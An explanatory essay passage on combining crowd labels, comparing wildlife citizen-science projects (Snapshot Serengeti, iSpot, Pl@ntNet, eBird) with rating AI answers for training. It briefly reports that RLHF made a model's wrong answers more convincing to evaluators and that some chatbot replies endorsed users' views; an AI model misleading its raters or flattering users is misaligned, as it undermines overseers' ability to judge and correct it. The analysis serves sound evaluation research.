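- "nothing here" from each of the first five volunteers;
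- ten "nothing here" votes in total;
- ten matching votes for a species or combination of species; or
- 25 votes that named an animal, whether or not they matched.

Volunteers labeled images faster than the cameras took them, so the site showed many images again. Images with animals received 11 to 57 votes each, about 27 on average. The species with the most votes became the label, and every vote counted equally.

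*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared these labels with experts' answers for 3,829 randomly chosen images. The labels matched the experts' answers on 97.9% of the images. Single experts agreed with the final expert answers slightly less often, at 96.6%, because people going through thousands of photographs get tired and misclick.

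To find out how many volunteers were needed, the researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets of votes for the same images:

| Volunteers per image | Labels that matched the experts |
|---|---|
| **1** | about 85% |
| **5** | 90% |
| **10** | 95% |
| **20** | about 98% |

Five independent raters who were each right 85% of the time would produce a correct majority 97% of the time. The volunteers fell short of this mainly because their errors were correlated, since some images are hard for everyone. The draws could also include the same person's vote twice, which explains a little of the gap. Even so, going from one volunteer to ten removed about two-thirds of the errors.

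Accuracy varied a lot between species. It was 100% for giraffes and hippopotamuses, 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, which are small relatives of the hyena. Labels for some very rare animals, such as civets and striped hyenas, were still often wrong even with 30 volunteers. Swanson and colleagues suggest that people have few chances to learn to identify rare species and are especially keen to report them.

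The project's data paper, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, reports an overall accuracy of 96.6%, which matches the figure for single experts only by coincidence. The 96.6% is based on 4,149 image sets, including some with several species, whereas the 97.9% is for images in which volunteers typically reported one species. The larger sample had 142 errors. In 65 of them the volunteers' combined answer was the wrong species, in 42 it included one correct species but missed another, and in five it included an extra species. In the other 30, the experts thought that nobody could identify the animal.

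The data paper also shows that labels can be wrong more often when mistaken votes go to one lookalike. The label was right for 99% of Thomson's gazelles but only 82% of Grant's gazelles, and nearly all the wrong labels for Grant's gazelles were "Thomson's".

These accuracy figures may be slightly too high. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the vote or found an image especially difficult, so if an expert confidently made the same mistake as the volunteers, the label counted as correct. The experts also checked only images that the volunteers had said contained animals, so the 97.9% doesn't account for animals that everyone missed.

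### How sure is the vote?

Swanson and colleagues calculated three measures of confidence for each image. Fraction support is the share of votes for the winning species. Fraction blank is the share of volunteers who clicked "nothing here" on an image that the vote eventually classified as containing an animal. The third, Pielou's evenness index, measures how widely the votes were spread among species. If S is the number of species that volunteers named and pᵢ is the share of votes for species i, leaving out blanks, then

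evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln S

It is 0 when everyone names the same species and 1 when every named species gets the same number of votes.

For one image of a spotted hyena, ten volunteers chose spotted hyena, two chose warthog, one chose jackal and one chose wildcat. The shares are 10/14, 2/14, 1/14 and 1/14, so the numerator is 0.24 + 0.28 + 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.90. Dividing by ln 4, or 1.39, gives an evenness of about 0.65. Fraction support is 71% and fraction blank is zero.

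Evenness was the best guide to whether a label was right. Labels were correct for 99.8% of images with an evenness score below 0.5, compared with 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. The hyena image is in the less certain group, though its label, like most in that group, was right. A researcher who needs very accurate data could send only the less certain images to an expert.

With few votes, a low evenness score means that everyone agreed. If four of five people name one species and the fifth names another, evenness is already 0.72.

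Fraction blank was the best indicator of whether an image could be identified at all. Some volunteers who saw part of an animal apparently clicked "nothing here" instead of guessing, so removing the "I don't know" button didn't remove all the information about uncertainty. But it forced volunteers to answer even on images that nobody could identify, and these images accounted for 29 of the 79 errors in the main test.

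### When nearly everyone is wrong

If 27 raters all wrongly believe that clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin, fraction support is 100% and evenness is 0. These are the best possible scores, because both measures detect only disagreement.

Wildwatch Kenya, another Zooniverse project that used plurality voting, had a similar problem. Egna, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches*, had experts review the project's images, including those that volunteers had called empty. Only 83.4% of the labels for images with animals were correct, and nearly 90% of the errors were missed animals. In one picture with a giraffe far in the background, nine volunteers said "empty" and one said "giraffe", so the picture was labelled empty.

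When volunteers noticed an animal, they usually named it correctly. But Wildwatch Kenya's cameras took one photograph at a time, and volunteers saw them in random order. The experts saw them in sequence and could notice small changes between them. Egna and colleagues recommend taking three photographs in a burst. They also blame open grassland and the cameras' sensitivity settings, so the number of photographs may not explain the whole difference from Snapshot Serengeti. Still, if one volunteer can't see a giraffe in a photograph, ten more would probably miss it too, and they would need a better view of it.

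A unanimous vote is less trustworthy when more of the items are misleading. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, 1.4% of their unanimous answers are wrong. With the mixture of ordinary and misleading items described earlier, individual accuracy is still 70%, but 11% of unanimous answers are wrong. Kohli found a similar figure for the nine AI raters. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, judged against the majority vote of 100 human annotators. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

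In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), raters judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, which people can often tell from the words. Unanimous labels were more reliable than split ones. An expert who relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with 96.3% of the unanimous labels but only 71.8% of the split ones.

Whether more raters help or harm can depend on how often the thing they are looking for appears. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, called blasts, in images of white blood cells. When half of the images showed blasts, larger groups missed fewer of them. When only 10% did, and the students knew this, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts and larger groups missed more. People tend to say "no"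 more often when they expect few positives. Raters who expect nearly all of a chatbot's answers to be right may similarly overlook the rare bad one.

### Which judgements of AI output are similar?

A panel that judged a model well before training might judge it badly afterwards, because RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Volunteers who label photographs of Serengeti animals don't have this problem. If they keep mistaking Grant's gazelles for Thomson's, later photographs won't look any more misleading.

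Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers chose from a fixed list that nearly always included the right species, and they could compare the photograph with the features shown on the screen. Even a guess was useful, because someone who couldn't identify an antelope's species could still tell that it wasn't a porcupine. But an untrained rater's guess about a drug interaction may only reflect which answer sounds more convincing, so it is safer to let raters abstain than to copy the project's rule against "I don't know".

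Some judgements of AI output do meet these conditions:

| Question for the raters | Would more raters help? |
|---|---|
| **Did the model refuse the request?** | Yes. The answer is visible in the text. |
| **Does the summary contradict the article beside it?** | Usually, if raters have time to read the article. |
| **Which reply is easier to understand?** | Yes, as a survey of readers' opinions. |
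| **Is this advice about two drugs correct?** | Only if raters who don't know the answer don't lean too far towards the wrong one. |
| **Which medical answer is better overall?** | Not reliably, because style can outweigh an error that few people notice. |

For the third question, more raters give a better estimate of what people similar to them prefer. The jury theorem doesn't really apply here, because it requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes.

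The choice of raters matters for ordinary preference labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority choices of crowdworkers and experts on the same pairs of AI answers. The two groups chose opposite winners for 9.2% of the pairs in one dataset and 8.5% in another. The experts may not have been right each time, but hiring more crowdworkers from the same pool probably wouldn't resolve most of these disagreements. Both groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the few models in each dataset, so the disagreement matters more to a developer who trains on individual labels than to one who only wants a rough ranking.

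A developer can't tell from a panel's accuracy alone whether to make the panel larger. In the emotional-support study by Chi and colleagues, the majority of about three lay raters caught 60% of the replies that endorsed the user's view. If the raters' errors were independent, each rater would have caught about 57%, and a panel of 27 would catch roughly three-quarters. But if nearly all raters spot the endorsement in some replies and nearly all miss it in others, the larger panel would still catch about 60%.

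A developer can test whether more raters help by collecting about 20 labels on each of a few hundred items with known answers, then drawing smaller panels from them, as Swanson and colleagues did. If accuracy keeps rising from one rater to five to ten, more raters are worth paying for. The developer should check each subject separately, since an overall average can hide poor results on the hard ones.

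## How can a system work out which raters to trust?

A developer can give more influence to the raters who are usually right instead of adding more raters. This requires a way to find out how accurate each rater is and a rule for turning that accuracy into a weight.

### The best weights for independent raters

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone votes. A rater who is right with probability p votes for A. This vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is correct as it would be if B were correct, so it multiplies the odds on A by that amount. If raters' errors are independent, we can multiply their factors together, or add up the logarithms, which gives the same result. The best weight for each vote is therefore

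weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Rater's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| **40%** | −0.41 |
| **50%** | 0 |
| **60%** | 0.41 |
| **90%** | 2.20 |
| **99%** | 4.60 |

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and outvotes five opposing raters who are each right 60% of the time, because their combined weight is 2.03. A sixth opponent raises that to 2.43 and reverses the result. Both decisions are close, since the 90% rater has a 54% chance of being right against five opponents and a 44% chance against six.

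A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The rule overcounts raters whose errors are correlated. If all six of the 60% raters rely on the same half-remembered advice about antibiotics, their combined weight should be 0.41. The rule is also very sensitive to small differences in accuracy near 100%. A rater who answered all 20 test questions correctly would have an infinite weight if we treated that record as their true accuracy.

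### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both the raters' accuracy and the correct labels from the votes alone. It uses a general technique called expectation-maximisation. A computer estimates the labels from the votes, scores each rater against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

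Suppose three raters judge whether pairs of drugs are safe to take together, and one of them, Tom, skips the last pair. For simplicity, assume that each rater's accuracy is the same for every pair and that safe and unsafe pairs are equally common.

| Drug pair | Priya | Tom | Leo | Chance that it is safe, from the vote shares | Chance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | safe | safe | safe | 100% | 97% |
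| **2** | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 33% | 10% |
| **3** | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0% | 3% |
| **4** | safe | safe | unsafe | 67% | 90% |
| **5** | safe | – | unsafe | 50% | 66% |

Priya gets full credit for pairs 1 and 3, two-thirds for pairs 2 and 4, and half for pair 5. That makes 3.83 out of 5, or 77%. By the same method, Tom scores 83% and Leo 63%.

For pair 5, Priya's vote multiplies the odds of "safe" by 0.77/0.23, and Leo's divides them by 0.63/0.37. The resulting odds are 1.9, or a 66% chance, which breaks a tie that a majority vote could not. When the computer scores the raters again using the last column, Priya's score rises to 88% and Tom's to 94%, while Leo's falls to 49%, so his votes will now hardly count.

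The full method gives each rater a table instead of a single figure. The table lists the probability that the rater will give each label, for each possible correct answer. It can therefore describe a rater who calls every pair safe, and so is always right about safe pairs and always wrong about dangerous ones.

### When the method trusts the wrong people

Leo lost influence because he disagreed with the others, and specialists can lose it in the same way. Suppose three lay raters and two pharmacists judge ten drug pairs. Everyone is right about six. The other four are unsafe combinations, like simvastatin and clarithromycin, but all three lay raters call them safe.

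| | True accuracy | First estimate | Second estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lay raters** | 60% | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| **Pharmacists** | 100% | 76% | 63% | 60% |

The method exactly reverses the two groups' accuracies. Starting from a better guess would not solve this, because the wrong answer fits the votes better than the right one. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it treats three lay raters making the same four mistakes as less likely than two pharmacists doing so. Adding more drug pairs of the same sort would increase the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

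In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. They trained a language model on biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The model scored 19% when trained on Dawid–Skene labels and 35% when trained on all the raw votes. The two bad raters made their mistakes independently, but were wrong so often that they outvoted the good one.

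Some correct answers from outside the vote can fix the problem. Suppose the developer in the pharmacist example already knows that two of the four misleading pairs are unsafe. After one round, the method estimates the lay raters' accuracy at 72% and the pharmacists' at 88%, and it goes on to choose the pharmacists' answers on the other two pairs. With only one known answer in this example, the method still chooses the lay raters' answers.

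### iSpot's reputations

iSpot, a wildlife site created by researchers at the Open University in Britain, anchors its votes by giving a few recognised experts a high reputation in advance. Everyone else has to earn theirs. Silvertown, Harvey and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the identification of organisms*, describe how this works.

Each iSpot user has a separate reputation in each of eight groups: birds, fish, amphibians and reptiles, mammals, invertebrates, plants, fungi and lichens, and other organisms. (A ninth score, for general activity on the site, doesn't affect names.) Suppose Maya says a butterfly is a ringlet and Owen agrees. iSpot adds their invertebrate reputations. If the total passes a threshold, "ringlet" becomes the likely identification. If several names pass the threshold, iSpot chooses the one with the highest total.

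Maya's reputation then rises by an amount that depends on Owen's. She can earn at most one point, and to earn the full point she needs agreement from an expert or from several people whose smaller reputations add up to enough. Owen earns nothing for agreeing.

The site gradually came to depend less on its chosen experts. In January 2010 they proposed or agreed with 60% of the identifications, and four years later that share was about 40%. The share of observations that received a name did not fall, so other users could keep up with the work, although the names they gave may have been less accurate.

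As an outside check, the researchers sent 46,736 British plant and moth records to another recording site, iRecord. Experts there examined 3,287 and verified 94% of the plants and 92% of the moths. These are good results for photographs from the public, but the experts examined only about 7% of the records, which may not have been a random sample.

Silvertown and colleagues also examined 14,611 British observations for which users had proposed two different names. They report that the reputation system improved accuracy in 57% of these cases. In another 25% it chose a more exact name, such as a species instead of a genus, and in 18% a less exact one.

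The 57% is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts every case in which the winning and losing names were equally specific, such as two species of butterfly, and assumes that the winner was right. The researchers say they had no other measure of accuracy for these observations. So the figure describes the kinds of dispute the system settled, but we can't use it to work out how often it settled them correctly.

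### Can people cheat?

Silvertown and colleagues consider three ways to cheat a reputation system and argue that none is worth trying on iSpot:

- Users could abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one. But iSpot reputations never fall, so this would only throw points away.
- They could agree with names they don't believe. But agreeing earns no points.
- They could create fake accounts to support their main one. But new accounts have no reputation, so their support is worth almost nothing.

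This is persuasive for a hobby site where the reward is a badge. If reputation decided who got paid work, people would have more reason to look for weaknesses. For example, two established users could agree with each other's names without needing fake accounts.

Because points never fall, they measure how much someone has contributed as well as how accurate they are. A user who proposes 1,000 names and gets 30% right could earn up to 300 points, while one who proposes 200 and gets them all right could earn at most 200. The log-odds rule would give the first user much less weight than the second. Silvertown and colleagues reply that people with high reputations tend to guard them by naming only what they are sure of. Contractors paid per item may be less careful.

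The eight groups are also very broad. An expert on beetles has the same invertebrate badge as an expert on starfish. A plant reputation earned in Britain, which has fewer than 2,000 plant species, counts equally in South Africa, which has 22,000. The researchers think this causes few problems because experts mostly stick to what they know. An AI rater pool with one score for "medicine" would similarly rely on pharmacists to mostly avoid rating answers about surgery.

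A single score also doesn't show which mistakes a person tends to make. iSpot users mistook the green-veined white, a common butterfly, for the small white about ten times as often as they made the opposite mistake. A user's answer of "green-veined white" is therefore more trustworthy than the same user's answer of "small white", and a Dawid–Skene table could record this difference.

### Pl@ntNet's weights

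Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app, tries to identify its experts from their votes instead of choosing them in advance. In *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024) analyse part of its data, covering 11,425 species and 823,251 users. The full Dawid–Skene method would be impractical at this scale because it would need about 100 trillion numbers. The researchers also warn that measuring expertise by agreement with other users would give botanists less weight than the average person, partly because many of the species are rarely observed.

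Pl@ntNet therefore counts how many different species each user has identified correctly:

1. Every user starts with a weight of 0.74.
2. For each observation, the species with the most weight behind it becomes the label.
3. The label is valid if the weight behind it is at least 2 and makes up at least 70% of all the weight on that observation.
4. Each user gets one point for every species they have identified correctly in their own valid observations. A species they have identified only in other people's photographs is worth a tenth of a point. The rounded total is n.
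5. The user's new weight is n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74. The process returns to step 2 and repeats until it settles.

| Species identified (n) | Weight |
|---|---|
| **0 or 1** | 0.74 |
| **2** | 1.01 |
| **7** | 1.91 |
| **8** | 2.05 |
| **100** | 8.23 |
| **1,000** | 28.4 |

Two newcomers who agree have a combined weight of 1.48, which is too little to make a label valid, but three have 2.23, which is enough. A user who has identified eight species can validate an observation alone. If two newcomers both choose a different species, the first user's choice still becomes the label, but Pl@ntNet treats the observation as invalid because that choice has only 58% of the weight. A user who has identified 100 species would have 85%, and the observation would be valid.

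Counting species rewards breadth, since someone who photographs a thousand daisies gets only one point for them. Pl@ntNet gives more credit for a user's own observations because that user saw the plant in the field, where it is easier to identify.

Once users reach eight species, the rule treats each new plant they name as valid immediately. That plant also counts towards n unless other users have enough weight to dispute it, so a confident person could build up a large weight from mistakes that nobody checks.

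### Did the weights work?

To compare Pl@ntNet's rule with others, Lefort and colleagues identified 98 botanical experts among the users. They used the 26,811 observations that at least one of these experts had voted on, and treated the expert's answer as correct.

The alternatives were a simple majority vote, an agreement rule that weights users by how often they match the majority, and a two-thirds rule modelled on iNaturalist's, which needs at least two votes. The last column below covers the 1,263 observations on which users disagreed. It shows how many of the species that experts identified in those observations also appeared in each rule's labels.

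| | Labels that matched the expert | Experts' species recovered in disputed observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 97% | 71% |
| **Agreement weighting** | 98% | 73% |
| **Two-thirds rule** | 60% | 41% |
| **Pl@ntNet** | 99% | almost 90% |

The two-thirds rule scored badly mainly because Lefort and colleagues counted every discarded observation as an error. About 36% of the test observations apparently had only one vote, so the rule could not have scored more than 64%, and it scored 60%. On disputed observations, the labels it accepted were more precise than those from majority vote or agreement weighting, but less precise than Pl@ntNet's. However, it kept only 23% of the 6.7 million observations in the full dataset.

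The high scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because the experts' own votes almost certainly helped produce the labels. If the researchers had left those votes out, the observations with a single vote would have had no label, and majority vote could not have reached 97%.

On about 95% of the test observations, every vote matched the expert's, so no rule could choose a different species. The rules can therefore be compared only on the 1,263 disputed observations. Given the overall scores, majority vote must have matched the expert on between a quarter and a half of these, and Pl@ntNet's rule on at least two-thirds.

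So the weights did help. The algorithm had no information about who the 98 experts were, but it still gave their votes enough weight to win most of their disputes. The test doesn't show how accurate the labels are when no expert has voted, which is the usual situation. To test that, the researchers could remove the experts' votes, recalculate all the labels and weights, and compare the results with the experts' answers.

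### Asking raters what others will say

Sometimes raters have no track record. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. His scoring method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so people do best by answering honestly even when they believe their opinion is rare.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose between answers. Its rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people expected.

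Take the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most of Nevada is east of most of California, so many people say east, but Reno is actually further west. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, give some illustrative figures:

| Answer | Share of people who give it | Share of people they expect to say "west" |
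|---|---|---|
| **East** | 70% | 10% |
| **West** | 30% | 15% |

The average prediction for "west" is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15% = 11.5%. Its actual share of the vote is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it, although it lost the vote.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes even though it isn't. People who know these rates, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, which is lower than they predict, so the answer is no.

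In the original tests, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote across 490 questions. It made 48% fewer on questions about American state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge questions, where participants had mostly predicted that answers would be split fairly evenly. Those predictions gave the method little information to use. The method also improved dermatologists' judgements of 80 skin lesions.

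The art questions show how the method can help a panel of specialists. When professionals judged a work worth $100,000, each had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes was enough to call a work expensive.

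Later results are less impressive. Rutchick and colleagues had people predict American football games, elections and basketball games:

| | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| **Football, everyone** | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| **Football, best scores on a knowledge test** | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| **Elections, everyone** | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| **Elections, people who called themselves experts** | 77.3% | 71.8% |
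| **Elections, best scores on a knowledge test** | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| **Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans** | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method was slightly better among people who had shown that they knew the subject, and worse among people who only said they did. The gains are small enough that they could be chance. In football, the gain among the best scorers was 2.5 games out of 216. Forecasting is also a hard test for this method because nobody knows the result of a game in advance, while some people do know a geographical fact such as where Reno is.

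*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the method did not improve on majority vote for a panel of language models. The paper suggests that these models have less of the systematic bias that the method exploits in people.

A related method is based on who can predict whose mistakes. In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021), people who solved a probability puzzle correctly also predicted the most common wrong answer. Similarly, a pharmacist could predict that many people will think clarithromycin is safe to take with simvastatin, while those people may not know that the two drugs can interact. On one question, the method identified the correct answer even though only three people had given it.

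Developers could try this with preference labels by also asking raters, "What percentage of other raters will choose answer A?" In the earlier example, the correct answer about simvastatin won 44% of comparisons. It would be surprisingly popular if the raters had expected it to win less than that. This seems plausible if most of those who chose the wrong answer thought their choice was obvious.

But a fringe belief can also be surprisingly popular. If 15% of raters believe that statins don't lower cholesterol, and raters on average expect only 5% to say so, the rule will choose the false answer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also can't help when no rater knows the answer. It is therefore safer to ask a pharmacist about a surprising result than to use it as the final label.

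### Learning whom to trust during training

Researchers have begun to estimate raters' reliability from the labels that train language models. REALM, Ghiasvand and colleagues' method, does this while the model is learning. It treats each label as coming either from someone who knows the answer or from someone who guesses. If K is the number of options and β is the rater's expertise, the chance that the rater gives a particular label is

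β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) / K

Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together. If a rater's labels look random, β falls towards zero and those labels stop affecting the model. Unlike majority vote or Dawid–Skene, this works even when each item has only one label, because the model can compare raters across similar questions.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real crowdworkers' labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. It beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. It made no real difference on a fourth dataset, in which trained raters were all about equally good. For the test, the researchers deliberately combined the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers, so an ordinary group of raters would probably benefit less.

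REALM is weakest on questions with two options, the usual format for preference labels. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, REALM estimated the expertise of a rater who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28. It also needs a fixed list of answers. The researchers used it to train models to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, not to train a reward model.

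In the hardest PIQA simulation, two of the three raters gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, so most of the training labels were wrong. When training gave all three raters equal weight, the model scored 26%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With REALM it scored 76%, almost as high as the 78% it reached when trained on the true answers. The labels alone could not have shown which rater to trust, since they fit better with the two inaccurate raters being the reliable ones. The model had probably learned enough before this training to recognise which rater's answers made sense.

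This anchor can fail when there are more bad raters. A smaller model with one good rater and nine bad ones scored 44% on PIQA, again worse than guessing. Relying on what the model has already learned is also risky in subjects where it has learned something false. If it has learned that clarithromycin is safe with simvastatin, it may treat the pharmacist as the unreliable rater.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene directly to preference labels. The method estimates how often each rater says "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" for each possible true preference. It then drops the pairs it estimates to be ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

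On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the new method raised one model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6% with a standard training method. With a different starting model, the win rate fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of the other comparisons favoured the new method.

Some of the improvement may come from removing doubtful pairs rather than from finding good raters. The method classed 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote. When Huang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators had felt least confident about, the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as the full method's. A second dataset didn't identify its raters, so they treated each label's position in the list as a rater. Scores mostly improved there too, even though labels in the same position may have come from many different people.

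"Reliable" here means consistent with the preferences the method inferred from everyone's votes. The benchmarks compare how good whole answers seem and don't test whether a lone specialist was right about a fact. MultiPref's annotators include some domain experts, so a useful check would be whether the method rates them as more reliable than the others on questions in their own fields.

### What raters of AI answers would need

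To use any of these weights, a developer has to know who gave each label. Public preference datasets often leave this out, and even when they include it, many raters have labelled too few items for their reliability to be estimated well. In Pl@ntNet's data, 38% of users had voted only once. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest reliability estimates had mostly labelled very few items, so their low scores reflected a lack of data rather than bad judgement.

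Even a moderate number of test questions leaves a lot of uncertainty about a rater's accuracy. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%, which gives a log-odds weight from about 0.3 to 2.4. With 160 out of 200, the interval for the weight narrows to about 1.0 to 1.7.

A rater's record also has to be in the right subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested a version of REALM with a separate expertise value for each rater on each of three question sets. When each simulated rater was good at only one set, their largest model scored 61%, compared with 55% when all raters were trusted equally. But the researchers specified which set each question came from. A developer would have to decide how finely to divide medicine, and finer divisions leave fewer labels for judging each rater in each one.

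Known-answer items can provide the outside anchor, as the two known drug pairs did in the pharmacist example. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such items for preference labels, and models annotators' behaviour as ranging from following an ideal score to choosing at random. But raters who share a false belief can do worse than random on the questions it affects. Easy test questions won't reveal this, so the known-answer items need to include questions that mislead people.

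A rater's record can go out of date when the model changes. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, accuracy fell from about 57% before RLHF to 41.5% afterwards, so the best weight for a typical evaluator's vote would have changed from 0.29 to −0.34. A developer who kept using the old weights would treat a vote for an answer as evidence that it was right, when the vote was now evidence that it was wrong. Raters therefore need new test questions drawn from the current model's answers.

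## When should a specialist decide instead of the crowd?

Specialists usually have to supply the known-answer items that developers use to test raters, and they can overrule labels that the crowd got wrong. But they have time to review only a small share of the labels, so someone has to choose which ones they see.

### How eBird chooses what its experts check

eBird is a website and app on which birdwatchers record which species they saw, how many, where and when. Most records have no photograph, so other users can't check them as they can on iNaturalist. eBird relies instead on automatic filters and volunteer experts.

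A filter lists the highest number of each species that local experts expect at each time of year. In eBird's example from Lubbock County, Texas, a report of 50 horned larks in June goes straight into the public database, but the filter flags a report of 51. The limit for barn swallows is zero in winter, so the filter flags even one, and the limit for common ravens is zero all year.

When a report is flagged, the app immediately asks the birdwatcher for details, and the report stays out of the public database until a volunteer reviewer for the region has looked at it. The reviewer reads the details, looks at any photographs or recordings, and can email to ask for more before marking the report as accepted or unconfirmed. Rarer sightings need stronger evidence, so the first record of a species in a region has to be better documented than a common bird out of season.

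In 2017 the filters flagged about 4.1 million observations, or 4.6% of those submitted. Reviewers accepted 57.4% of these and rejected the other 42.6%, or about 2% of all submissions. Reviewers also reject true sightings that come with too little evidence, so the rejection rate isn't an error rate.

eBird had more than 1,300 reviewers according to *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018), and more than 2,000 according to another count from the same year. Since 2002, they had spent over 190,000 hours reviewing almost 23 million observations, or about 30 seconds on each. A good photograph or description can settle a case in a few seconds, but some regions have only one or two reviewers, and reports there can wait a long time.

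### Believable mistakes get through

The filter checks whether a report is likely, not whether it is true. Suppose someone in Lubbock County sees a common raven and records it as a Chihuahuan raven, which looks very similar. The filter allows up to ten Chihuahuan ravens, so the mistake enters the database without review.

In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested eBird's checks by submitting false records under the names of 196 invented birdwatchers. eBird accepted all 19,295 records that fitted its filters. Another 93 were slightly outside the expected range or season, and reviewers accepted 27 of these and rejected or never acted on the other 66.

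All 93 sightings that Streby and colleagues tested on eBird were invented, so reviewers were right to reject 71% of them. Those rejections don't support the paper's conclusion that eBird would also reject at least 71% of true but slightly unexpected sightings. Someone who had really seen the bird might have had a photograph or a convincing description, whereas the invented birdwatchers used stock phrases. The 27 acceptances are more informative because they show that reviewers can let a false report through.

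A related and more convincing worry is that if experts use accepted records to set the next filter, their old expectations will look better supported than they are. This is because a report of a species that really has moved into a new area has to pass review, while a report that mistakes a bird for a species expected in the area does not. eBird does update its filters, in some regions every week, and runs old records through the new ones.

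Believable mistakes can also distort research. Gorleri and Areta, writing for the British Ornithologists' Union, describe checking the labels on photographs of two South American flycatchers that are very hard to tell apart. Only 2% of the "Chilean elaenia" labels were wrong, but 173 of the 1,348 "small-billed elaenia" labels (13%) were, and 113 of those photographs showed Chilean elaenias. The mistakes were concentrated in autumn, when young Chilean elaenias migrate through the other species' range. With the wrong labels included, small-billed elaenias seemed to leave two weeks later than they really did.

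These two species are an unusually hard case. Across 377 songbird species in Argentina, 97% of more than 104,000 eBird photographs had the right name, but the labels were much less reliable for about one species in ten.

eBird has two partial remedies. Anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can report a wrongly labelled photograph, though this doesn't help with the many records that have none. Reviewers can also tighten a filter where they expect a particular mistake. According to Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, they may do this for the red-headed woodpecker during events that attract beginners, who often use that name for the more common red-bellied woodpecker.

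A developer could have a pharmacist write a rule that sends every answer mentioning both simvastatin and clarithromycin to a specialist, even if the answer sounds reassuring and many raters approved it. The pharmacist only has to think of the dangerous pair once. Such rules don't help with mistakes nobody anticipated.

Rules about what an answer contains can also miss what it leaves out. Christopher Wood made a similar point about eBird in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca. He said people worry first about false reports, but the bigger problem is birds that observers fail to notice. A chatbot's answer may likewise contain no false statements but omit a warning the patient needed.

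### Implausible, disputed or random?

Besides looking for implausible claims, a developer can send specialists the items on which raters disagree, or pick items at random. Each method finds different errors:

| What specialists see | Errors they can find | Errors they will mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Implausible claims** | Claims that break a rule somebody wrote in advance | Believable mistakes and omissions |
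| **Items on which raters disagree** | Mistakes that some raters noticed | Mistakes that nearly all raters share |
| **Random items** | A few errors of every kind | Any error outside the sample |

Suppose raters have labelled 10,000 answers about drugs and 400 of the labels are wrong. In 100 of these cases, the raters approved a claim that breaks an obvious rule, such as one recommending a dose ten times too high. In another 100, the raters were split. In the remaining 200, the claim looked ordinary and all the raters made the same mistake. A pharmacist has time to check 500 answers.

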